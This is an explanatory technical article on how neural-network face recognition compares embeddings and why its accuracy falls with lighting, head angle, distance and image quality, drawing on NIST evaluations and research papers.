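# Face recognition by neural networks: why its matches are hard to explain and why it loses accuracy with lighting, camera angle and image quality

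## How does a neural network decide that two photographs show the same person?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces to determine whether they show the same person. It is used to unlock phones, to check travellers against their passports at airports, and to help police search millions of booking and driving-licence photographs for a person in a surveillance image. Current systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training on example images, not from rules written by a programmer.

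The network only converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers call this list an embedding, or a template in older biometrics terminology. A separate, much simpler program compares two embeddings and calculates a similarity score. The system declares a match when the score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides the use of these systems into enrolment, when an operator stores the embeddings of known people, and recognition, when the system compares a new photograph with the stored ones.

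### From hand-made descriptions to trained networks

In the 1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe's program needed a person to mark the landmarks of each face by hand. In a 1966 passage that Kim and colleagues quote, Bledsoe and his co-authors described the difficulty as the "great variability in head rotation and tilt, lighting intensity and angle". Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. The methods of the 1990s and 2000s tried to handle this variability by describing faces in ways that researchers had fixed in advance. Eigenfaces rebuilt each face as a weighted sum of standard face-like images, while local binary patterns recorded the texture around each pixel. Eigenfaces did badly when lighting or expression changed, and early systems often needed controlled poses and lighting.

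Facebook's DeepFace, released in 2014, learned its features from about four million photographs. The usual test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of some 13,000 web photographs on which a program has to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Deng, Guo and colleagues report in *ArcFace* (2018) that DeepFace scored 97.35% on this test, Google's FaceNet scored 99.63% in 2015, and the ArcFace network scored 99.83% in 2018, compared with 97.27% for individual humans.

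*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) judges those scores out of date and the test easy even then, because it tolerates a very high rate of false matches. The report is an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs algorithms on photographs that their developers never see. It provides much stronger evidence of improvement. Algorithms from at least 30 developers beat the best algorithm of late 2013, and error rates in searches of large galleries had fallen to about a hundredth of their 2010 level. The report attributes these gains to the wholesale replacement of older algorithms by deep networks.

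### From photograph to similarity score

A detector, usually a neural network, scans the photograph and draws a box around each face. Landmark software then locates five points: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The system rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points fall close to fixed positions, then cuts out a square around them, commonly 112 by 112 pixels. This alignment removes differences in tilt, size and position between faces, but it cannot turn a sideways-facing head towards the camera because it only moves the picture within its own plane.

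The crop enters the embedding network as 37,632 numbers (112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each). A widely used design, the residual network or ResNet, passes them through about a hundred layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds the results. The version that Kim and colleagues describe has about 65 million weights. The network outputs 512 numbers, which have no meaning outside the network that produced them. Commercial developers keep the formats of these outputs, called templates, secret. In the 2019 evaluation, Grother and colleagues found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, with no prospect of a common standard.

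Comparing two embeddings takes little computation. The software usually scales each one to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then multiplies each number in one embedding by the corresponding number in the other and adds up the products. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

A example with three-number embeddings shows the procedure. Suppose the first photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0, which add up to a score of 0.96, corresponding to an angle of about 16 degrees. Suppose a third photograph gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Comparing it with the first gives products of 0, 0.48 and 0, for a score of 0.48 and an angle of about 61 degrees. With a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the first and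 second photographs as the same person but rejects the first and third. A real comparison works the same way but adds 512 products.

A score of 0.96 does not mean there is a 96% chance that the photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST slides from 2024, warn that scores are neither probabilities nor "percentage matches" and that no standard governs their scale. In their example, one company's algorithm scored two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, at 7438.78, and another company's scored them at 0.38308. Both scores were strong matches, at a level that fewer than one in two million different-person pairs reach. The probability that two photographs show the same person also depends on how likely that was before anyone compared them, which cannot be learned from the photographs themselves.

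The system's owner therefore sets the threshold as a matter of policy. A bank that fears impostors will choose a high one and turn away more of its real customers. A score below the threshold does not establish that the photographs show different people, because a poor photograph of the right face also produces a low score. As Grother and colleagues point out in the 2019 evaluation, developers do not build these algorithms to prove that two faces are different.

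### Training on known people, comparing strangers

This works only if the network places photographs of the same person close together on the sphere and photographs of different people far apart. It is trained to do this. Developers collect a large set of labelled photographs (Deng and colleagues used 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people) and train the network to pick the right person from the whole list for each picture. During training, each person on the list has a reference direction on the sphere, a kind of centre for that person's photographs. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network did with each picture, and the training program adjusts the weights and the centres step by step to reduce the loss.

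The ArcFace loss, which Deng and colleagues introduced, is for a single photograph

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

and training averages it over a batch of photographs. Here y is the person whom the picture really shows, θ_y is the angle between the picture's embedding and that person's centre, and θ_j is the angle to the centre of some other person j. The sum runs over everybody else on the list. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right person. When the share is close to 1 the loss is close to 0, and as the share shrinks the loss grows without limit.

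Because a cosine can't exceed 1, Deng and colleagues multiply every cosine by a scale factor s, set to 64, before taking the exponential. With s at 1 and 85,000 people on the list, even an embedding lying exactly on its own centre and at right angles to all the others would get a share of about 0.00003 (ignoring m), and the loss could never come near zero. With s at 64, the share can approach 1 and the loss can approach zero.

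The margin m, which gives this family of losses its name, is a fixed angle added only to θ_y, so that during training every picture counts as further from its own centre than it is. Deng and colleagues set it to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Suppose a picture lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the only other one. Without the margin, the cosines are 0.77 for the right person and 0.50 for the wrong one, so the loss is almost zero and training hardly moves the picture. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 69, the right person's cosine drops to 0.36, below the wrong person's, and the loss rises to about 8.7. Training then keeps pulling the picture towards its own centre until it is clearly nearer to that centre than to the other. Another margin loss, CosFace, subtracts a constant from the cosine instead, and some later ones, such as AdaFace, vary the margin with the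 quality of the image.

Travellers at an airport gate are probably not among the 85,000 people on the list, but the network can still compare their faces because the list is used only for training. Once training ends, developers discard the centres and keep the part of the network that turns a crop into 512 numbers. To sort so many people across photographs that differ in pose, light and age, that part had to compute quantities that change little between pictures of one person and a lot between people. These quantities also vary among people who are not on the list. A new face has no centre of its own, but two pictures of it should still land near each other.

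A network that separates the people it was trained on is not guaranteed to separate others, so the evidence has to come from tests on unfamiliar people. Deng and colleagues removed from their tests anyone who also appeared in the training data. In one experiment with a smaller training set, pictures of people in that set lay on average 38 degrees from the middle of their own cluster, and the nearest neighbouring cluster was 66 degrees away. For the strangers in Labeled Faces in the Wild, the angles were 28 and 67 degrees. The 28 degrees overstates how tightly the strangers' pictures cluster, because that set has barely more than two pictures per person and the middle of two pictures is bound to lie close to both. The distance between neighbouring clusters, however, was about the same for strangers as for people in the training set.

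*Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) repeats the usual view that the margin helps a network generalise to people outside its training data. In Deng and colleagues' own comparison, the size of the benefit depends on which loss ArcFace is compared with. When the task was to match frontal with side views, ArcFace got 95.56% of pairs right. The same loss on the sphere without a margin got 89.79%, but an ordinary classification loss without the sphere got 94.39%.

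### Checking a claim and searching a gallery

Verification (1:1) compares two images to test a claimed identity, as when a traveller presents a passport. Identification (1:N) compares one image, called the probe, with a gallery of N enrolled people to determine which of them, if any, it shows. Each task can produce two kinds of error, and each kind has its own rate.

| Task | Error rate | What it measures |
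|---|---|---|
| Verification | False match rate | Share of different-person pairs that the system accepts |
| Verification | False non-match rate | Share of same-person pairs that the system rejects |
| Identification | False positive identification rate | Share of searches for people not enrolled that return someone above the threshold |
| Identification | False negative identification rate | Share of searches for enrolled people that miss them |
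| Identification | Rank-one miss rate | Share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person is not the top candidate |

*Gallery Sampling for Robust and Fast Face Identification* (2023) calculates the false negative rate only from searches for people enrolled in the gallery, and the false positive rate only from searches for people who are absent from it. An operator can't use either rate alone to work out what share of the system's reported matches are wrong, because that share also depends on how often the person sought is in the gallery.

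The rank-one miss rate ignores the threshold, so it can make a system look better than it would be in automatic use. If the right person heads the list with a score of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the search counts as a success by rank but a failure by threshold. In the 2019 evaluation, Grother and colleagues reported that for at least 5% of images, a search would often put the right person first, but with a score too low to tell apart from a false match without looking at the pictures.

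Raising the threshold lowers the false positives but raises the false negatives. Testers therefore fix one error rate and report the other. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST's current identification test compares miss rates with the false positive identification rate held at 0.003, or three searches in a thousand. A claim that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" doesn't, by itself, specify the type of error, the threshold or the gallery size.

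### What a larger gallery does

A threshold that is strict for a single comparison can be too loose for a search. At a passport desk with a false match rate of one in a million, an impostor who presents a random stranger's passport would get through once in a million attempts. Searching a gallery of 12 million people for somebody who is not in it takes 12 million comparisons, so the same threshold would return about 12 wrong people on average.

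The chance of returning at least one follows from a formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. A search for an absent person stays clean only if every single comparison falls below the threshold, so

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

where FPIR is the false positive identification rate and FMR the false match rate. For a gallery of 1,000 people and a false match rate of one in a million, this gives about 0.1%. For a million people it gives 63%, and for 12 million it is so close to 100% that only about six searches in a million would come back empty. The common shortcut of multiplying N by the false match rate gives the right average number of false matches, 12, but it approximates the false positive identification rate only while the product stays far below 1. To hold that rate at NIST's 0.003 in a gallery of 12 million, the false match rate would have to be about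 one in four billion.

The formula applies to algorithms that carry out a search as N separate comparisons. Most do, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not, and that some of these adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate constant as the gallery grows. False matches are also more common between people of the same sex, age group and origin, whereas the formula gives every pair of strangers the same chance of being confused. The chance of a false match for a given probe therefore depends mostly on how many similar people the gallery contains.

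Searches become less accurate as the gallery grows, even when the false-positive rate is held constant. Kim and colleagues searched for 202 people, filmed by surveillance cameras at a US defence site, in a gallery of good photographs of the same people. When they added 10,000 strangers to the gallery, the share of searches that put the right person first fell from 62.0% to 48.4%. The share that found the right person with false positives held at 1% fell from 46.1% to 38.0%. The surveillance footage was the same in both tests, but a larger gallery is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the person being searched for.

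### Searches without a threshold

Police investigators commonly search with no threshold. The software ranks the whole gallery by score and returns the top candidates, say 8 or 50, for a person to examine. The list is never empty, because some enrolled face always has the highest score. Grother and colleagues point out in the 2019 evaluation that a system that returns a fixed number of candidates therefore has a false positive identification rate of 100%. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) notes that every result is a false positive if the person in the probe is not enrolled.

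Investigators work this way because a weak score may come from a bad photograph of the right person, and a threshold would hide that person from them. But they must then reject all the wrong candidates themselves, judging faces that the algorithm picked for their resemblance to the person in the search photograph. In their 2024 slides, Grother and colleagues show a search for a match to a photograph of one presenter's sister. They had added a picture of the presenter to the 12 million booking photographs being searched. Ten algorithms returned the presenter as the top candidate, with weak scores that a high threshold would have excluded.

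A larger gallery makes the look-alike at the top of such a list more convincing. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with witnesses in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Using an ArcFace network and cosine similarity, they searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 booking photographs for men whose own pictures they had removed, then put the top-ranked innocent man from each search into a lineup with five moderately similar faces. The larger the gallery, the more likely participants were to pick the innocent man, and the more confident they were in doing so. The experiment used only eight target faces, all African-American men, so the size of the effect may differ for other groups. Its largest gallery was also far smaller than the databases that police search, which Argueta and colleagues put at tens of millions to more than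 70 billion images.

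## How do lighting, camera angle and distance change the image of a face?

An embedding network works only from pixel values, which depend on the positions of the lights and camera as well as on the person's face. Basic physics and geometry are enough to calculate how much lighting and camera position change an image, without reference to any network. Ordinary changes in lighting alter the pixel values more than replacing one person with another does.

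### How brightness depends on the light

The simplest model of a matt surface is the Lambertian rule. Each patch of skin has a reflectance ρ, the share of the incoming light that it sends back. For a light of strength 1, the brightness of the patch in the photograph is

$$I = \rho \, \max(0, \cos\theta)$$

where θ is the angle between the direction the patch faces and the direction of the light. A patch that faces the light squarely is at its brightest. As it turns away, the same beam spreads over more skin, and past 90 degrees no light reaches it at all, which is why the formula never goes below zero.

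Moving a light can change the image of a face more than replacing the person does. Suppose a very simplified face has two flat, matte cheeks, one facing 40 degrees to the left and the other 40 degrees to the right, both with a reflectance of 0.6. Each cheek's brightness is its reflectance times the cosine of the angle between the light and the direction the cheek faces, so frontal light gives both a brightness of 0.46. If the light moves 60 degrees to the left, the left cheek brightens to 0.56, while the right cheek, now 100 degrees from the light, receives no direct light. A second person with the same face shape but a reflectance of 0.5 would have a brightness of 0.38 on both cheeks under frontal light, only 0.08 less than the first person.

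| Picture | Left cheek | Right cheek |
|---|---|---|
| First person, frontal light | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First person, light from 60° left | 0.56 | 0 |
| Second person, frontal light | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Under frontal light, the two people differ in brightness by 0.08 on each cheek. The first person's two pictures differ by 0.10 on one cheek and 0.46 on the other. A program that compared brightness pixel by pixel would therefore match the first person with the second instead of matching the first person's two pictures.

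Rescaling every picture to the same average brightness cancels the effect of a stronger or weaker lamp, but in this example it makes matters worse. The two frontal pictures become identical, because a matt surface with reflectance 0.5 under a lamp of strength 1.2 looks exactly like one with reflectance 0.6 under a lamp of strength 1. The side-lit picture still has one bright cheek and one black one. Real faces also differ in shape and markings, so rescaling does not erase every difference between them. Real skin also has shiny highlights, and light from walls and sky usually keeps the far cheek from being completely black.

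Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, also found that two pictures of the same man can differ more, when the lighting or head angle changes, than pictures of two different men. They photographed 25 men without glasses or beards, positioning each so that his eyes and nose fell on fixed reference lines, and changed one condition at a time. They counted a face as missed if its two pictures differed more from each other than one of them differed from another man's picture taken under the same conditions. Comparing raw brightness missed all 25 faces when the light moved from left to right, and confused each man with all the others. It also missed all 25 when the men turned their heads by 34 degrees, but none when they smiled.

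The experiment covered 107 ways of representing a picture, including edge maps and filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. When the light changed sides, the best representation, a filter tuned to horizontal features such as the mouth and eyes, missed five of the 25 men. When the head turned by 34 degrees, every representation missed more than half. Smaller changes caused far fewer errors. The best representations missed 8% when the light moved only from the side to the centre, or when the head turned by 17 degrees.

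People who had learned some of these faces recognised them in new pictures more than 97% of the time. With the pictures upside down, their accuracy fell to 89% for a new light direction and 85% for a new view. An inverted picture contains the same edges as an upright one, so Adini and colleagues concluded that people must use more than edges and filters, probably knowledge of faces in particular.

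### Can any calculation cancel the light?

The failure of 107 representations doesn't rule out a better one, but Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs proved in *In Search of Illumination Invariants* that the ideal one does not exist for matt objects in general. This ideal, an illumination invariant, is a quantity computed from a picture that stays the same however the light moves but differs between at least some objects. They showed how to construct, for any two pictures, a single surface that would produce the first under one lamp and the second under another. An invariant would therefore have the same value for both pictures. Since this holds for every pair, it would have the same value for every picture and could not distinguish any objects.

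The construction is easiest to follow with one lamp straight ahead and the other exactly to the side. For any patch, the side-lit brightness divided by the front-lit brightness equals the slope of the surface. If a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the side-lit picture and 0.4 in the front-lit one, a slope of 0.5, or about 27 degrees, with a reflectance of 0.45 produces both values. Repeating this for every pixel and adding up the slopes along each row gives a surface that fits both pictures, even if one shows Alice and the other shows Bob.

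With this pair of lamps, though, the surface is a painted ramp that slopes the same way across the whole picture, and no human head has that shape. The theorem covers every surface that satisfies the rule. It assumes matt surfaces, distant point lights and pictures without shadows, though an extension allows for light bouncing between surfaces. A system that has learned what heads look like can rule out the ramp. Adini and colleagues had similarly cautioned that an earlier, weaker impossibility result need not apply to a limited class of objects.

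Chen and colleagues settled for a quantity that lighting changes only a little, the direction in which brightness rises fastest at each pixel. At the edge of an eyebrow, for example, this direction usually runs across the edge, wherever the lamp is. They measured how stable the direction was in 1,280 photographs of 20 inanimate objects under 64 different flashes, and used those statistics to compare faces.

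A second approach uses several pictures of a person to predict other pictures of them. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, treated a picture with n pixels as a point in a space with n dimensions and asked which points are possible pictures of one object from a fixed viewpoint as the light varies. A picture taken with two lamps on is the sum of the pictures taken with each lamp alone, and making the light twice as strong doubles every pixel value. The possible pictures therefore form a cone, a region that contains the sum of any of its members and every brighter or dimmer copy of them.

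For a matt, convex object under distant lights, as few as three pictures can determine the whole cone. The light has only three components (sideways, vertical and towards the face), so a picture under any lamp is a weighted sum of three others, with negative values set to zero for shadow. The crude face with two cheeks is two-dimensional, so it needs only two pictures. Frontal light gives both cheeks a value of 0.46, and light from 30 degrees left gives 0.59 for the left cheek and 0.21 for the right. Light from 60 degrees left equals 1.73 times the 30-degree light minus the frontal light. The same sum applied to the pictures gives 0.56 for the left cheek and −0.10 for the right, which becomes 0. These values match those in the table, so the 60-degree picture can be calculated from the other two.

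Human heads don't fully meet these assumptions. For example, the nose casts a shadow on the cheek, which can't happen on a convex object. The pictures of any object still form a cone, but three of them may not be enough to construct it. Belhumeur and Kriegman used six almost shadowless photographs of one face to generate convincing new ones with hard shadows across the nose. They conjectured that each object's cone lies close to a space of few dimensions. If different people's cones are also well separated, recognition should be possible even in extreme light.

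*Nine Points of Light* credits Basri and Jacobs with finding that nine dimensions are enough to approximate accurately the images of a convex matt surface under varying lighting. A patch of matt skin collects light from a whole hemisphere, so it averages away the fine detail of the lighting and keeps only the broad patterns. The nine dimensions correspond to one uniform pattern, three that are brighter on one side than the other, and five of the next degree of fineness. Cast shadows raise the number somewhat. For pictures taken from a single viewpoint, Ramamoorthi, in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability*, cites earlier experiments in which images of largely matt objects lay very close to a five-dimensional space.

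For a given face, the 12,544 brightness values of a grey 112-by-112 crop depend, to a good approximation, on about nine numbers describing the light. This makes lighting a much smaller problem than the number of possible lighting arrangements suggests. It is still difficult because the nine basic pictures that these numbers combine differ with each person's shape and skin.

Chen and colleagues compared both approaches on 450 pictures of ten people under 45 lighting directions. The gradient method used one frontally lit picture of each person, while the others used pictures lit from within 12 degrees of the front. No method made an error when the light was within 25 degrees of the front.

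| Method | Errors, light 25–50° off centre | Errors, light 50–77° off centre |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw brightness | 11.7% | 65.0% |
| Three-dimensional subspace for each person | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Cone for each person, without cast shadows | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Direction of the brightness gradient | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Cone for each person, with cast shadows | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison shows that a picture taken in strong side light still contains enough information to identify someone. But telling ten people apart in laboratory photographs is easy by current standards, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a gallery of millions. A passport database usually holds one photograph per person, too few to construct a cone. A learned system would have to infer from other people's faces what heads have in common, and use that to estimate how a particular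 head would look in different light. These theorems leave open whether training will achieve this.

### Turning the head

Yaw is the turn of the head to the left or right relative to the camera, and pitch is its tilt up or down. Either one moves each point of the face by an amount that depends on its depth. With a yaw of ψ, a point x millimetres to the side of the centre line and z millimetres in front of the eyes appears at a sideways position of

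$$x' = x\cos\psi + z\sin\psi$$

Yaw shifts the eyes and nose relative to each other in the image, and alignment cannot undo this. Suppose the eyes are 63 millimetres apart and the tip of the nose is 30 millimetres in front of them. From the front, the nose appears midway between the eyes. At 30 degrees of yaw, the eyes appear 55 millimetres apart and the nose is 15 millimetres off centre, more than halfway to the far eye. At 60 degrees, the eyes appear 32 millimetres apart and the nose is 26 millimetres off centre, beyond the far eye.

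By 60 degrees, part of the face is also out of the camera's view. The far cheek of the crude face, which pointed 40 degrees to the side, now points 100 degrees away from the camera. A patch of skin is invisible when it faces more than 90 degrees from the camera, just as it is dark when it faces more than 90 degrees from the lamp. The nose can also hide the skin behind it, as it can cast a shadow. Engineers call this self-occlusion. No processing can recover the hidden cheek from that photograph. A system can estimate how it looks by assuming that faces are symmetrical, but the estimate will miss a scar or a mole on the hidden side.

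Turning the head also changes the shading. If the lamp stays in front and the crude face turns 30 degrees to the right, its cheeks have values of 0.59 and 0.21, the same as if the head had stayed still and the lamp had moved 30 degrees to the left. Most photographs with a large yaw therefore differ from a passport picture in both shape and shading.

The theoretical results for viewpoint resemble those for lighting. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that three-dimensional objects in general have no geometric invariants. They also cite Ullman and Basri, who showed that the views of one object are often weighted sums of a few basic views. Applying this second result requires several views of the same object, so it is limited by the same shortage of pictures per person.

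### Close-range perspective

The formula for yaw assumes that the camera is far away. When the camera is close, the nearer parts of the face look larger, because size in a picture is inversely proportional to distance. Suppose the ears are 12 centimetres behind the tip of the nose. If a phone is held 30 centimetres from the nose, the ears are 42 centimetres away, so the nose looks 40% larger relative to the ears. It also looks about 10% larger relative to the eyes, which are 3 centimetres behind it. At 3 metres, these figures fall to 4% and 1%.

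Zooming in or cropping later does not remove the distortion, because both enlarge all parts of the picture equally. A selfie and a passport photograph can therefore show the same face with different proportions, even if both are sharp, evenly lit and frontal.

### How few pixels a distant face gets

Moving the camera back reduces the distortion but leaves fewer pixels on the face. A camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers a strip 2d × tan 30° wide at a distance d. At 3 metres the strip is 3.46 metres wide, which gives 554 pixels per metre, or about 35 pixels between eyes 63 millimetres apart. At 10 metres the strip is 11.5 metres wide, only about 10 pixels separate the eyes, and the whole face is some 25 pixels across. Software must enlarge the face several times to fill a 112-pixel crop, and it can only calculate the extra pixels from the existing ones.

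As a person walks towards a surveillance camera, their face covers more pixels, but the camera often films it from a steeper, less favourable angle. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, collected faces from commercial surveillance cameras mounted 2.5 to 3.5 metres high, with pitch angles of 15 to 30 degrees. Suppose the example camera is 3 metres up and films someone whose face is 1.6 metres above the floor. When the person is 10 metres away, the downward angle to the face is only 8 degrees, and there are 10 pixels between the eyes. At 2.5 metres, the angle is 29 degrees, and there are about 36 pixels between the eyes.

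### What else the camera loses

**Exposure.** Most image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. If someone stands in front of a bright window and the camera sets its exposure for the window, the face is recorded with only the lowest few values. If a white card beside the face would record as 12, cheeks that are 0.46 and 0.38 times as bright as the card record as 6 and 5. Brightening the file later widens the gap between those two numbers but restores none of the values between them. Overexposure also loses detail permanently, because everything above the top of the scale is recorded as 255.

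**Noise.** Photons arrive at random, so the count in a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. The cheeks of the two people in the example differ by about 17%, so in dim light a single pixel is barely enough to tell them apart. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the noise but also removes fine detail.

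**Motion blur.** A longer exposure collects more light, but the face can move during it. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.7 centimetres in 1/30 of a second. At 3 metres from the example camera, that smears each point of the face over 26 pixels, three quarters of the distance between the eyes. An exposure of 1/250 of a second cuts the smear to 3 pixels but collects only about an eighth of the light, which makes the image noisier.

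**Compression.** The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely or drops them. A block covers a small patch of skin in a large portrait, but nearly the whole gap between the eyes in a face where they are 10 pixels apart.

These losses tend to occur together, because a distant face at night is small, dark and often moving. Jiang and colleagues built a collection to study bad surveillance pictures, but it leaves out many of the worst. They gathered 11,164 face pictures over two months of filming indoors, outdoors and through car windows, and kept 5,004. They discarded near-duplicates, faces smaller than 96 by 96 pixels, faces turned more than 60 degrees and faces with large accidental obstructions.

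The cameras in that study switched on automatic face enhancement when conditions were poor. Enhancement can make a face look sharper, but Jiang and colleagues warn that it may also add texture and structure that the person does not have. An investigator who sees only the enhanced picture cannot tell the added detail from what the camera recorded.

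## Why does training on millions of faces not remove the problem?

Training teaches a network to ignore changes in light and angle, but only the kinds that occur in its training pictures. Adding pictures of a missing condition can teach the network to handle it, but more training pictures cannot restore detail that a camera never recorded. Many surveillance images lack most of the detail that distinguishes one person from another.

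### What a network learns about light and angle

Suppose the training set contains two pictures of Alice, one lit from the front and one from the left. If the embedding of the side-lit picture is too far from Alice's centre, the training program adjusts the weights so that the output depends less on the lamp's position. Thousands of other people in the set also have side-lit pictures, and a change that improved Alice's embedding but made theirs worse would raise the total loss. Training therefore favours calculations that work for heads in general. This is how a network can recognise someone who wasn't in the training set from a single reference picture, whereas the lighting cones of the 1990s needed several pictures of each person.

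The same is true of yaw, and networks have largely learned to handle it. In the CFP-FP test, a network judges whether a frontal picture and a side view show the same person. Kim and colleagues' history of the field lists a best result of 99.32% of pairs judged correctly.

That tolerance depends on what the training pictures contain. The same history compares networks trained on about half a million real photographs with networks trained on as many computer-generated ones. With the best generated set, accuracy fell only from 99.38% to 98.87% on the easy web photographs of Labeled Faces in the Wild, but from 96.91% to 88.97% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles. The generated set may have too few side views, or side views that do not quite keep the person's identity. A network can therefore do almost perfectly on ordinary portraits without having learned to match them with profiles.

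### What the training sets contain

Most public training sets consist of celebrity photographs from the web. *WebFace260M* (2021) started with the names of celebrities, including three million people in the film database IMDB, and collected 260 million faces of four million people. When a photograph showed several faces, it kept only the largest, and only if the detector gave it a high enough confidence score. This removes most strangers in the background, but also most of the small and blurred faces.

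A web search for an actor also returns pictures of other people. Nobody could check so many labels by hand, so programs group the faces and discard those that do not fit. The extended version of the paper, *WebFace260M* (2022), reports that this cleaning left 42 million faces of two million people, with an average of 21 pictures per person and as few as three for some. It also reports that fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong, compared with more than 50% in MS-Celeb-1M, the source of the 5.8 million pictures in MS1MV2. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M have since withdrawn it because the people in it had not consented.

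WebFace has labels for pose, age, race, gender, hats, glasses and masks, but not for lighting, sharpness or type of camera. The published pose chart covers yaw but not pitch. The numbers of steep downward views and infrared pictures are therefore unknown, but the collection method makes both rare. Photographers usually take pictures of actors from about eye level, in visible light, with the face large in the frame. A surveillance camera three metres up may instead produce a small infrared picture of the top of someone's head.

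More pictures of the same kind bring small gains. Kim and colleagues report results for one network design trained on three sizes of WebFace. At a false match rate of 0.01%, its false non-match rate on IJB-C, a mix of web photographs and video, fell from 2.78% with 4 million training pictures to 2.42% with 12 million and 2.18% with 42 million. They conclude that the benefit levels off at around 42 million pictures.

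More training pictures help even less with very poor images. TinyFace is a set of faces cropped from crowded scenes, with an average size of 20 by 16 pixels. Tripling the WebFace training set from 4 to 12 million pictures raised the share of TinyFace searches in which one network ranked the right person first from 72.02% to 72.29%. Switching from MS1MV2 to the 4-million-picture WebFace set had raised it more, from 68.21% to 72.02%, although MS1MV2 has more pictures of fewer than half as many people. That gain could come from the larger number of people, cleaner labels, or both.

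### Misplaced landmarks

A poor image can cause errors before it reaches the embedding network. In the surveillance example, a face 10 metres from the camera had 10 pixels between the eyes. If the landmark software places one eye 2 pixels too high, the line between the eyes tilts by 11 degrees. In a portrait with 100 pixels between the eyes, the same error tilts the line by about 1 degree. Fitting all five landmarks averages out some of this error, but blur and darkness usually affect all five.

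Kim, Su and colleagues (2024), in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*, demonstrated the weakness with handwritten digits. A small network classified 98.1% of ordinary test digits correctly, but only 77.27% after the digits had been shifted, rotated or resized in ways absent from its training data. The researchers also tested face networks on unaligned crops straight from the detector, and the networks always did worse than on aligned crops.

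The proposed remedy modifies a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the picture into patches and calculates how much weight to give every other patch when processing each one. In ordinary versions, this weight can depend on the distance between two patches. The modified version also accounts for where a patch lies relative to the five facial landmarks, so it treats the skin below the left eye similarly wherever that eye appears in the crop. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) uses the same method for long-range cameras.

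The gains are largest where landmarks are hardest to find. For transformers trained on the 4-million-image WebFace set, *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026) lists TinyFace scores of 74.03% without the method and 75.80% with it, and CFP-FP scores of 98.94% and 99.01%. Misalignment therefore probably explains only part of the remaining errors on tiny faces, although the method itself needs landmarks and cannot correct for badly wrong ones.

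### Too little detail to encode

An average TinyFace picture has 320 pixels, about a fortieth as many as a 112-by-112 crop. If two people differ mainly in details smaller than a pixel, such as the edge of an eyelid or a small mole, their pictures may be almost the same.

Activation maps, which show where a network's internal responses are strong, suggest that it relies on coarser features when a picture is poor. Narayan and Patel found strong responses to skin texture and the eyes, nose and mouth in sharp pictures, but to the broad shape of the face, which is similar in many people, in poor ones. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that beyond a moderate level of atmospheric turbulence, recognition networks start to treat the distortion as a feature of the face.

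### Crowded embeddings

Unrecognisable pictures of different people tend to gather in one region of the sphere, so a badly blurred picture of Alice can land far from her other pictures. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*. They took pictures of eight celebrities and made them gradually worse with blur, obstructions and other damage. As the faces became unrecognisable, the embeddings of all eight people moved towards the same cluster.

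They then took 10,000 face images from a training set, damaged a tenth of them and ran a program that groups similar embeddings. The damaged images formed a cluster more than a hundred times larger than any other. The same thing happened with poor-quality images from a detection test that had not been artificially damaged. This cluster mixed dark, blurred, tiny and partly hidden faces, so visual similarity alone does not explain the grouping. In *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023) also found that many hard-to-recognise tiny faces lie close to such a cluster.

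Crowding produces both kinds of error. Suppose good pictures of Alice and Bob have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the centre of the cluster is (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that poor image quality moves each embedding 70 degrees towards that centre, to about (0.34, 0, 0.94) and (0, 0.34, 0.94).

| Comparison | Similarity score | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Alice, good Bob | 0 | Correctly rejected |
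| Good Alice, poor Alice | 0.34 | Missed |
| Poor Alice, poor Bob | 0.88 | Falsely matched |

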